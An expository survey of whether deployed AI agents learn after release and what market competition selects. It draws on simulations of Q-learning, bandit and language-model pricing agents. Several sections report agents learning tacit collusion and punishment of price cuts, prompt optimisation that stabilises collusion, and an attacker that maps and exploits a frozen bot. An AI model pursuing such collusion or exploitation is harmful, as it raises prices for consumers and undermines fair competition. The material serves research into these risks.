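# Whether deployed AI agents learn in use or only when retrained, and what market competition can then select

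## What it means for a deployed agent to learn

A deployed AI agent is a program that acts for a person or firm under live conditions after its developer has released it. Many of these agents set prices. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau, reports that more than 60 companies in Canada sell algorithmic services that they say help businesses optimise prices. Where many such agents compete, owners tend to keep and copy the ones that earn more. What this process can favour depends on what changes in an agent after release. If agents respond to experience in different ways, and owners copy those ways of responding, markets may come to favour particular kinds of learner. If agents stay as released, markets can favour only particular fixed behaviours and the developers who are good at replacing them.

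Two sellers offer the same phone case on an online marketplace. One is a bot that keeps a table with a number for each price it might charge in each situation, and it adjusts the table after every sale. The other is a language-model agent. Its weights, the numbers inside the model that were set during training, stay the same while it works, but its software gives it a log of recent sales before each pricing decision. After a slow weekend both sellers cut their price, which raises the question of which of them learned.

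Under a usage common in machine learning, only the bot learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, equates learning with updating weights, and likens a chatbot that consults stored notes to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself. The Competition Bureau instead contrasts rules-based pricing algorithms, which change only when a person rewrites the rules, with AI-driven ones, which collect data on how the market reacts and keep updating the data behind their prices. The language-model seller also does this through its log, although its model's weights don't change. European law leaves both cases open. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats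 that adaptiveness as optional.

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can observe, such as "if the rival charged 1.70 last round, charge 1.65". A *learning rule* says how experience changes later behaviour, for example how a profit figure changes the next price. *Learning dispositions* are lasting features that can differ between learning rules, such as how fast they adapt, how much they experiment and whose payoff they pursue. *Deployment* is the period of live use. The *deployment setup* is everything around a model that shapes its behaviour in that period: the prompt, the memory, the history it is given, its tools and how often it acts. A *retraining cycle* is the interval between releases of new weights.

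### State, decoding and update

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, describe both kinds of seller with one notation. At time $t$ an agent has an internal state $Z_t$. A decoding function $\phi$ turns that state into a policy $\pi_t$, and an update function $\omega$ combines the state with the latest experience $S_t$ to produce the next state:

$$\phi(Z_t) = \pi_t, \qquad \omega(Z_t, S_t) = Z_{t+1}$$

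The learning rule, in these terms, is $\omega$ together with whatever part of $\phi$ determines how a changed state shows up in behaviour.

For the bot, $Z$ is the table. A standard method for such bots is Q-learning, in which each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging price $p$ after the sellers' last pair of prices $s$. With 15 possible prices and two sellers there are 225 price pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. Decoding is simple: the bot looks up the current pair and charges the price with the highest entry, except that with a small probability it picks a price at random. That random choice is *exploration*, trying actions that look worse in order to find out whether they are better. The update changes one entry per round:

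$$Z_{t+1}(s,p) = Z_t(s,p) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{p'} Z_t(s',p') - Z_t(s,p)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future profit, which the longer version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sets at 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far one experience moves the entry. Suppose the entry is 5,000, the bot earns 300 this round, and the best entry for the new situation is 6,000. The target is then 300 + 0.95 × 6,000 = 6,000. A bot with $\alpha$ = 0.5 raises the entry to 5,500, and one with $\alpha$ = 0.005 raises it to 5,005. The two bots might hold identical tables and charge identical prices today but still differ in a learning disposition.

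For the language-model seller, $Z$ is text. In Luo and colleagues' version, it contains past prices, the model's plan and an "insight" that the model wrote in the preceding round. The model's weights and the constant part of the prompt determine both $\phi$ and $\omega$. In the marketplace example, $\omega$ is very simple, since ordinary software appends one line to a log. Nearly all the computation happens in decoding, when the model reads the log and chooses a price.

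Which seller learned depends on what counts as a "situation", which the notation leaves open. To estimate a language model's policy, Luo and colleagues defined the situation as the last pair of prices and asked the model for a price 16 times in each situation, even though the prompt contained the whole history. On that definition, the policy changes as the log grows. If the situation instead includes the entire log, the seller has one very large policy from release to retirement. The bot's program is likewise a single unchanging function from its complete sales record to prices, apart from its random draws. Calling an agent "fixed" therefore tells a reader little without also stating where $Z$ is stored, who can write to it and how long a change lasts.

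### Three places to store a change

An agent's behaviour can change because its stored parameters change, because the text it reads changes, or because its developer releases a new version.

| Where the change sits | Example | What writes it | Typical timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | The pricing bot's table | The bot's own program | Minutes per update, weeks or months for a large shift in prices |
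| Text: the context | A sales log in the prompt | The surrounding software, sometimes the model | Minutes to hours, until the session ends |
| Text: memory files | Notes on a rival's habits | The model or its operator | Days to months, until someone or something overwrites them |
| The next released version | New weights under a new name | The developer | Usually months |

*Online learning* means changing stored parameters during live operation, after each action or small batch of actions. Its practical speed depends on how often the agent acts. Luo and colleagues base their timing on Amazon's 15-minute price updates, so 3,000 rounds last about a month and 10,000 about three months. At that pace, some well-known simulations look remote from commerce. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020 needed around 1.5 million rounds to settle, which would take roughly 43 years.

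*Context* is the text a language model is given when it acts, including instructions, past events and its own notes. Context is short-lived by default. Every session in Anthropic's coding agent starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, but instruction files written by people and notes written by the model carry knowledge from one session to the next. The company's more general *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists across sessions. A change stored there can last for months after the conversation that produced it, without any change to the model's weights.

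A *frozen model* is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind each model ID fixed and to releasing any update under a new ID. It can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, and it acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A language-model seller may therefore act slightly differently from one day to the next, even with the same weights and the same log.

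Luo and colleagues use their notation for play within one game, but it can also describe releases. If $t$ counts versions instead of sales, then $Z$ is the released weights, $S$ is whatever data the developer gathered since the last release, and $\omega$ is the *update procedure*, the developer's method of producing and approving the next version, including the data, the reward, the tests and the schedule. The boundaries between the three places are matters of degree. A retailer that retrains a small pricing model every night is doing something close to online learning. Transformer describes a Google research design, Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the large core model stays frozen.

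### What selection would require of a learning rule

*Selection* is the spread of some variants at the expense of others because they do better and are copied or retained. The biologist Lewontin (1970) gave the standard statement of its conditions in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can happen through an engineer copying a configuration file as well as through genes. Selection also does not require any company to go bankrupt. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in plentiful broth, and the strain that divides faster takes over. A pricing product can spread in the same way because its vendor signs up more customers.

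Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions for natural selection to whole AI agents. Agents vary in algorithms, data and computing power, developers adapt them from earlier versions, and those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace the others. These conditions are harder for a learning rule to meet because it is only one part of an agent.

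Variation would require sellers to differ in $\omega$, or in how $\phi$ responds to a changed state. Bots with different tables but the same $\alpha$ differ only in their current policies. If one vendor supplies every bot in a market, all with $\alpha$ = 0.05, the learning rate does not vary across that market, however much prices differ.

Some bots can do better than others only if those differences affect profit before the copying takes place. An owner who compares bots after one day has seen 96 price updates at Amazon's rate, and in so short a trial, most of the gap between the bots may come from the tables they started with.

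For a bot's way of learning to be inherited, the copy would have to carry the learning rule, but an owner can copy the table, the learning rate, or both. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a Darwinian population, in which inherited behaviour is fixed, with a Lamarckian one, in which individuals also learn and pass on their improvements. In its model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, whereas with inherited learning the time doesn't depend on that initial rarity. Copying an updated table is Lamarckian in this sense because it passes on what a bot learned, but a successor that started from the same table with a different learning rate $\alpha$ would learn at a different speed.

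Selection can also occur when none of the agents learn. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of one frozen model solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, which contained their standing instructions. They had no memory, received no feedback and never saw the payment rule. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token of output, it fell from 37% to 10%. Rewriting alone may explain some of the rise, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in a control without selection, though that change was too uneven across ten runs to be statistically significant.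 The fall is clearer evidence of selection on fixed policies because accuracy moved in the opposite direction in the control.

### The repeated pricing game

Most of the experimental evidence on competing sellers comes from one game. In each round two sellers choose prices at the same moment, shoppers respond, and each seller earns its margin times its sales. Then the sellers see both prices and play again. Luo and colleagues, like many others, use *logit demand*, in which seller $j$ attracts the share

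$$d_j = \frac{e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu}}{\sum_k e^{(a_k - p_k)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

of shoppers. Here $p_j$ is the price, $a_j$ is the product's quality, $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers, and the term with $a_0$ stands for shoppers who buy from neither seller.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers arrive each round, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to supply, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $a_0$ is 0. The *competitive price*, at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its price alone, is about 1.47, and each seller earns 223. The *monopoly price*, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.92, and each earns 337. In a single round, a seller can gain by undercutting the monopoly price. If it drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns 412 and the rival earns 200. When rounds repeat, the rival can respond in the next one, and a policy that punishes price cuts can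 make them unprofitable.

The *collusion index* places average profit per seller, $\bar{r}$, on a scale from the competitive profit $r^N$ to the monopoly profit $r^M$:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar{r} - r^N}{r^M - r^N}$$

If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 304, and the index is (304 − 223) / (337 − 223) = 81 / 114, or about 71%. The price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the index measures profit, and most of the extra profit comes from the first part of the price increase. Because the index uses the sellers' average profit, it doesn't show how that profit is divided. When one seller undercuts the other and they earn 412 and 200, the index is also a little above 70%, even though they aren't cooperating. The index can fall below zero, as it did when Luo and colleagues paired some separately trained Q-learning bots and stopped them from adapting.

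### Four views of where the learning happens

Four views compete over what, in a market of such sellers, does the learning:

- Pricing bots learn while they trade, because each result changes the stored numbers that produce their next price.
- Deployed agents are fixed policies, which owners can keep, copy or withdraw but which do not learn after release.
- A frozen model still learns from its context, because the log and notes it reads change what it does next.
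- The learner is the developer's update procedure, which turns experience with one version into the weights of the next.

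## The view that pricing bots learn while they trade

The bot with the table is the most direct evidence that pricing bots learn after release, because it changes its own later prices without a developer's help. Two such bots can come to prefer different prices after a single update from the same sale.

### One round of Q-learning

Suppose both sellers charged 1.70 in the last round. For that situation, the bot's table puts the long-run value of charging 1.70 again at 4.1, its highest entry, and the value of charging 1.66 at 4.0. Profits here are per potential shopper, so 0.25 means 250 in a market with 1,000 shoppers. The round then goes as follows:

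1. The bot would normally charge 1.70. This time it explores and draws 1.66 at random.
2. The rival chooses its own price at the same moment. Shoppers respond, and the bot earns 0.25.
3. The two new prices make up the next situation. The bot looks up its best entry for that situation, which is 4.2.
4. It adds the profit to the discounted value of the new situation: 0.25 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.24.
5. It moves the entry for 1.66 part of the way from 4.0 to 4.24. A learning rate of 0.15 gives 4.0 + 0.15 × 0.24 = 4.036. A rate of 0.5 gives 4.12.

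The sale changed the policy of only the bot with a rate of 0.5. When the situation next comes up, that bot will rank 1.66 above 1.70, because 4.12 is above 4.1, while the bot with a rate of 0.15 will still rank 1.70 higher.

After five updates, an entry's starting value still carries 44% of the weight at a learning rate of 0.15, but only 3% at a rate of 0.5. A bot with a high rate replaces outdated values quickly, but a few unusual rounds, such as a rival's random experiments, can also erase what it has learned.

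A separate setting, $\beta$, controls how quickly the bot reduces its exploration. Under a common schedule, the chance that it picks a random price in round $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, so it starts out choosing entirely at random and does so less often over time. With $\beta$ at 0.000004, the chance is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2% after a million.

### Exp3 and UCB

Q-learning of this kind keeps separate values for every pair of past prices. *Bandit* algorithms usually ignore past prices and keep one record for each price they can charge. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) argues that bandit algorithms are worth studying because a real seller typically sees only the profit from the price it chose, which is all these algorithms need.

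Exp3 gives each of $K$ prices a weight $w_i$ and draws price $i$ with probability

$$q_i = (1-\varepsilon)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

so that every price keeps some chance of a trial. After charging price $i$ and earning $r$, it multiplies $w_i$ by $e^{\varepsilon r/(K q_i)}$. Dividing by $q_i$ makes a profit from a rarely tried price count for more. Two prices that earn the same on average therefore gain weight at the same expected pace, even if the bot charges one of them ten times as often.

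UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", explores without choosing prices at random. In its basic form, it scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the bot has tried that price. Each further trial of a price shrinks its bonus. The bot then charges the price with the highest score. Suppose that, after 104 rounds, one price has averaged 0.30 over 100 trials and another 0.25 over 4 trials. Their scores are about 0.60 and 1.77, so the bot charges the second price, although its average profit is lower.

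### Sellers that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning bots into the repeated pricing game with logit demand, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round. The bots knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate ($\alpha$) and exploration schedule (set by $\beta$), and treated a session as settled once neither bot's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index was between 70% and 90% across all the settings, and 85% at the one the team examined most closely ($\alpha$ = 0.15, $\beta$ = 0.000004).

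To check whether prices were high only because the bots had failed to discover that undercutting pays, the researchers forced one bot to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow their tables again. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, which is still above the competitive price of 1.47. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. When the forced cut was the one with the greatest immediate gain, the rival's response made it unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

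The bots also priced much more competitively when punishment could not work. Lowering the weight on future profit to 0.35 reduced the index to 16%, and bots without a memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. No programmer had written the punishment, and its details varied between sessions with the history of play, so the experiment is good evidence that Q-learning can produce a strategy that was in neither the program nor the starting table. The evidence is limited even within the simulation, because both bots were playing a best response to each other in only about half of the sessions at the main setting, although the profit they missed was tiny.

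The bots took longer to settle the more they explored. They took an average of about 400,000 rounds with little exploration, 850,000 at middle settings and several million with the most exploration. The earlier figure of 1.5 million falls within this wide range.

### How the update rule moves prices

A stronger reason to locate the learning in the bot is that changing only its update rule can move a market from competitive prices to nearly monopoly ones. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared two rules in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Each unit cost 2 to supply, the monopoly price was 10, and the bots were initially set to pursue only current profit. Under *asynchronous* updating, a bot revised only the value it assigned to the price it had charged. Under *synchronous* updating, it also calculated what every other price would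 have earned against the rival's actual price, and revised all the values.

With synchronous updating, all 100 simulations settled at 2.13, a competitive price, after about 105 rounds. With asynchronous updating, they took about 4,600 rounds to settle, at a median price of 8.34. These bots had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so punishment cannot explain the high prices, which came from the bots' failure to learn that undercutting would earn more. Each bot started with values that were too high for every price, and it lowered a price's value whenever charging that price earned less than expected. Once both bots happened to favour the same high price, they split the market and had no reason to try another. At 8.34, each earned about 3.17 per round. Charging ten cents less would have earned about 6.24, but the bots' stored values for lower prices came from earlier rounds, in some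 of which the rival had charged even less.

Asker and colleagues also tested an intermediate rule based only on the fact that a higher price never sells more units. They then repeated the comparison with bots that remembered the last prices and gave future profit a weight of 0.95.

| What the bot updates | Final price when only current profit counts | Median final price with memory and future profit |
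|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | Median 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Also other prices, knowing that demand slopes down | Between 2.03 and 3.84 | 7.50 |
| Every price, using a full demand model | 2.13 | 6.25 |

In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attributed the difference from earlier work to exploration, which can be random or mechanical. They maintain that asynchronous bots learn genuine collusion when exploration is random. When Asker and colleagues added increasing amounts of random exploration to their memoryless bots, the median price fell from 8.03 to 4.15, which is about twice the competitive level. The two groups disagree about whether high prices reflect punishment or incomplete learning, but both trace the prices to features of the learning rule.

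Whether bandit algorithms keep prices high depends greatly on which algorithms compete. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated duopolies under five sets of market conditions, with 21 prices and 250,000 rounds per run. Exp3, Thompson sampling (which chooses each price in proportion to the chance that it is best) and a simple rule that occasionally sets a random price all ended close to competitive prices. UCB also ended close to competitive prices against other algorithms, but two UCB bots often kept prices high, with large differences between runs. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, explains how this happened in earlier UCB simulations. When demand is not too noisy, both bots estimate that the same prices are promising and try them at the same time, so neither finds out what undercutting would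 earn.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner also proved that when identical sellers all use any *mean-based* algorithms, their prices converge to the competitive level or very close to it, provided that demand is linear or goes entirely to the cheapest seller. An algorithm is mean-based if it almost never chooses a price whose average profit so far is clearly below that of another. The proof doesn't cover logit demand or the faster version of Exp3 used in the team's main experiments, so the evidence for those comes from simulation.

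More advanced algorithms can produce either competitive or collusive prices, and an algorithm's name is a poor guide to which. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared table-based Q-learning with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, and PPO, which adjusts a pricing policy directly. In the logit market, pairs of identical bots reached a collusion index of about 60% with tables, 10% with DQN and nearly 0% with PPO. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that PPO exceeded 80% within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues limited PPO to 15 prices, whereas Frick's bots could charge any price within a range.

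### Traits that profit could sort

If this view is right, a seller's learning rate, exploration schedule and objective are separate traits. A programmer can change the learning rate $\alpha$ without changing the other two. An owner of two brands could have each bot maximize the brands' combined profit instead of its own, which would change only the objective. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) models this kind of choice as a game between designers, who each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a weight on future profit before their Q-learners compete.

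To see whether the learning rate affects profit, Deng and colleagues paired Q-learners that had different rates. They used rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and ran each of the six unequal pairings 20 times. The faster learner tended to charge less and earn more. Its profit lead was large at 0.5 against 0.01 and small at 0.5 against 0.1. An owner who copied the more profitable bot in these pairs would spread the higher learning rate.

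However, a fast learner's lead is over a slower rival, so a market of fast learners does not necessarily earn more than a market of slow ones. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, joint profit tended to be highest when both bots learned slowly and explored for a long time, although taking either setting too far reduced it. A trait such as fast learning could therefore spread because bots that have it outperform their rivals, and still lower everyone's profit once it became common.

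Selection might also fail to settle on one learning rate. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* let sellers choose a learning rate between 0.3 and 0.7 along with a pre-trained policy for a contest of 10,000 rounds. In one equilibrium, sellers used a rate of 0.3 with probability 40% and 0.5 with probability 60%, and the collusion index stayed at around 40%.

Whether an update rule gives a firm an advantage can depend entirely on its rival's rule. Asker and colleagues found that in their simple market, a firm does at least as well with asynchronous updating as with synchronous updating, whatever its rival uses. It does strictly better only if the rival is also asynchronous, because a single synchronous bot is enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. An asynchronous bot that entered a market of synchronous ones would therefore have no profit advantage to help it spread.

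The traits also interact, even though they are coded separately. Calvano and colleagues point out that the weight a Q-learner gives to new information depends on both $\alpha$ and the discount factor, so changing the objective also changes the effective speed of learning. One bot's exploration also adds noise to the other bot's results. Selection by profit could still act on the traits, but it would favor combinations of them that do well against particular rivals.

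### The cost of learning on live customers

The main objection is that few firms would let a bot learn this way with real customers. Trying a random price once need not cost much. In the logit market with 1,000 shoppers, a seller whose rival charges 1.70 earns 304 by matching that price and about 283 on average by picking one of the 15 prices at random, a loss of 7%. But the experimenters had restricted the bots to prices roughly between the competitive and monopoly levels, a range that a new seller would have to discover. And in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand, a seller earns nothing at any price above its rival's.

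Time is the more serious problem, since table-based bots that change prices once every 15 minutes would take decades to settle. Frick explains why Q-learning needs so many rounds. Visiting each of the 3,375 entries 20 times takes 67,500 rounds, even if the bot chooses entirely at random. But bots can't learn to cooperate during that phase, because a rival that prices at random doesn't reward restraint or punish a price cut. They can learn this only once both bots explore less, and by then they rarely visit unusual situations.

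Defenders of the view can answer that better algorithms need less experience. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method whose neural networks also apply each result to similar prices and which can explore more where it is less certain. The algorithm reached its results in 50,000 rounds, or about 17 months at 15 minutes per round. It was faster but less reliable, as the average collusion index was only about 30%, and just 36% of the price cuts Frick tested were unprofitable.

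Bots that only need to find a good current price can learn far faster. The synchronous bots of Asker and colleagues would have needed about 26 hours at the same pace, though they also needed a correct model of demand and a view of the rival's price. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, most of the bandit algorithms reached competitive prices within a few rounds. The very long times come mainly from experiments in which bots condition on past prices and care about the future. Those times are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that live bots teach themselves to collude than against the claim that they learn. Bichler and colleagues object to the Q-learning literature on the grounds that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing, but this objection also applies more to the claim about collusion than to the claim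 about learning.

A retailer with a large catalogue can also save time by pooling results across products. Bandit algorithms can handle many products at once, and pooling results from 1,000 similar products would yield 50,000 observations in 50 rounds, or half a day. Pooling works only as far as the products have similar demand, and it multiplies the number of customers who see experimental prices. It also helps less with learning about rivals, because a retailer cannot tell from a thousand simultaneous sales how a competitor responds over the following week.

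The remaining reply is that firms can pre-train their bots. Calvano and colleagues note that a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time, so a firm can do most of the exploration in simulation, where a bad price loses no money. Coordination learned with one partner mostly failed with a new one, but the bots relearned in less than a tenth of the original time. Even that could take up to two years if each round lasts 15 minutes. Pre-training also supports this view only if the bot keeps updating after release. If a firm trains a table in simulation and then turns updating off, the bot it releases has a fixed policy.

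## The view that deployed agents are fixed policies

If a bot's owner turns off updating before release, the bot always charges the same price in the same situation. If most deployed agents work this way, sellers compete only through policies fixed before release. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) argue that firms train their bots offline because learning on live customers is costly and slow. Their Q-learning bots needed more than two million rounds on average to settle.

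In the simulations, high-cost sellers earned less while pricing at random than they would have at competitive prices. Low-cost sellers earned more, because almost every price available to them was above the competitive one.

### Trained in pairs, tested on strangers

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning bots in the logit market, with 20 possible prices and a memory of one round. They ran 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, and raised product quality in step with cost so that competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same. In training, the average collusion index ranged from 70% to 87% across cost levels. The team then switched off updating and exploration and gave each bot a new opponent.

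In the first test, the opponent came from a training run that differed only in its random seed. Collusion disappeared, and profits over the first 1,000 rounds were at the competitive level on average. Letting the bots play on until their prices settled made no difference. In the second test, the new opponent also had a different cost. The index fell by 72% on average, and most of the remaining extra profit went to the seller with the lower cost.

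This happened because each bot had fitted its policy to one partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still respond quite differently to a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the first test with 1,024 pairs and 15 prices. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 between training partners to 0.13 between strangers. It fell just as far when both strangers had settled on the same price in training.

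Eschenbaum and colleagues concede that firms would probably not stop updating. When they switched updating back on, without exploration, collusion returned. Once the bots had settled again, sellers with various combinations of costs earned 65% to 88% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. But this took so many rounds that they think it is unlikely to be feasible in a real market. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, a shorter workshop version, Eschenbaum and Zahn add that updating restores collusion only in the current environment. The sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* fall between the fixed-policy view and the previous one, because they combine a pre-trained policy with a rule for adapting it.

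In one case, the team trained bots that could see only their own last price. At the higher cost levels, these bots learned to charge high prices and kept charging them against strangers, and they did worse if they continued updating than if they stayed fixed. This gives firms a reason to freeze such bots, but both sellers updated in that test, so it doesn't show whether one owner would gain by freezing alone. Punishment cannot explain the high prices, because a bot that can't see its rival's price can't respond when the rival cuts it.

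### A fixed bot against an adversary

A rival can exploit a fixed policy. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) trained a Q-learning bot against a similar bot, discarded the training partner and put the trained bot in a market with an attacker. The attacker learned during live play, but the deployed bot did not update.

The attacker varied its own price and recorded how the bot responded, until it had mapped every pair of prices it could reach. It then calculated the repeating sequence of prices that would earn it the most. The mapping took at most 1,753 rounds, or about 18 days at one round every 15 minutes. Rocher and colleagues tested this attack on three bots from earlier research, each in its own market, with prices between 0 and 1 and no production costs. The table gives average profit per round, with the bot's profit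 first and its opponent's second.

| Market | Bot against a copy of its own algorithm | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller takes all, fixed demand | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.600 | 0.300 / 0.300 |
| Cheapest seller takes all, demand falls with price | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.000 / 0.243 | 0.091 / 0.091 |
| Logit demand | 0.278 / 0.233 | 0.229 / 0.363 | 0.255 / 0.255 |

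The last column shows an attack in which the attacker gives up some profit to keep the bot in service, since an owner whose bot suddenly earns nothing will probably switch it off or retrain it. In a separate experiment by Rocher and colleagues, the bot's policy changed only when its owner retrained it after each attack, and the attacker then mapped the new policy from scratch. Retraining restored some of the bot's profits, but both sides' profits tended to decline over ten episodes.

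Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found similar weaknesses in bots that seemed to deter price cuts. A single-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, in line with the earlier findings of Calvano and colleagues. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner, allowing many cuts in a row, it earned 17.5% more on average than the bot's existing policy. The punishment that Q-learning produces may therefore deter only the simplest undercutting, at least once the bots have stopped updating.

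### Language-model sellers as fixed policies

A language-model seller may read its entire sales log before each decision, so nobody could write its policy out as a table. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) still treats the policy as fixed. The owner chooses a prompt, and the policy is the resulting mapping from each possible history of play to a price or a set of probabilities over prices. It stays the same until the owner changes the prompt.

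In Collina and colleagues' model, $N$ sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. They set prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The agents' policies form an approximate equilibrium, meaning none of them could gain more than a trivial amount by switching to another policy. Such policies can hold the price at 1, for example if the agents would respond to any undercutting by charging much less forever. One owner then stops using an agent and sets prices by hand. The model assumes that this person follows a *no-regret* strategy, which over many rounds earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices.

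Their main result is that if this seller was earning no more than the median, the average winning price falls to at most the order of

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

This expression is about 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100, and the bound holds up to a constant factor. Total profit cannot exceed 1 per round, so with 100 sellers, one at or below the median earns at most 0.02. Pricing by hand cannot earn that seller much more, or it would already have had a reason to abandon the agent's policy. A no-regret seller does about as well as any fixed price, and always charging 0.5 would have earned 0.5 in every round in which all the rivals charged more. The rivals' lowest price can therefore have been above 0.5 in only about 4% of rounds. Repeating this step for every price gives the formula.

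The result depends on the condition about the median, because the price can stay near 1 if the most profitable seller is the one that switches. If $M$ sellers price by hand, the winning price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever policies the others follow. With five such sellers, this bound is 0.09.

Collina and colleagues separately analyze agents that detect the switch. Once these agents learn who switched and what strategy that seller follows, they form a new equilibrium, and the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. In one version, the agents keep charging 1 and ignore the person, who learns to charge slightly less and takes every sale. In another, the agents keep part of the profit. The main result therefore depends on agents that keep carrying out threats they settled on in advance. Collina and colleagues expect trained pricing bots to keep doing this, but think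 more capable language models may come to detect and adapt to such changes.

Since this model assumes fixed policies, it cannot show that real language models have them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a game about shared risk. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a stated probability that everyone loses their remaining units. When that probability is under one half, the group does best by contributing nothing.

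Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Several models identified the better option when the researchers asked them separately, but their contributions hardly changed. However, the models did respond to other players. When they played with scripted partners who always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. The experiment is good evidence of strong defaults, but ten rounds may be too few to show slower adaptation.

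### What owners would keep, copy or withdraw

On this view, competition acts on whole policies. The owner of a pricing bot copies its trained table, and the owner of a selling agent built on a language model copies the choice of model and prompt. The learning rate that produced a table has no further effect on prices after release, so it can spread only if developers keep using it to train new bots.

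Experimenters can remove live learning entirely. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which defecting scores higher in any one round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers turned the strategies into ordinary programs, so the language models took no part once play began. They then simulated a population in which successful programs tended to spread. Cooperative programs dominated under most conditions, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a follow-up with newer models.

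An owner can also change the policy by changing the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two sellers shared a prompt that at first contained no extra instructions. After each set of market trials, an optimization procedure used the results to write the next version of the prompt.

Which policy spreads depends on whom it competes with. Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in mixed groups and calculated which would take over if agents tended to copy higher earners. When all six agents in a population played in one group, the calculation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, split into random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at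 moderate and high risk by contributing an equal share. Within a single group, whoever contributes less always earns more than the others, but in a larger population they can earn less than agents whose groups did better.

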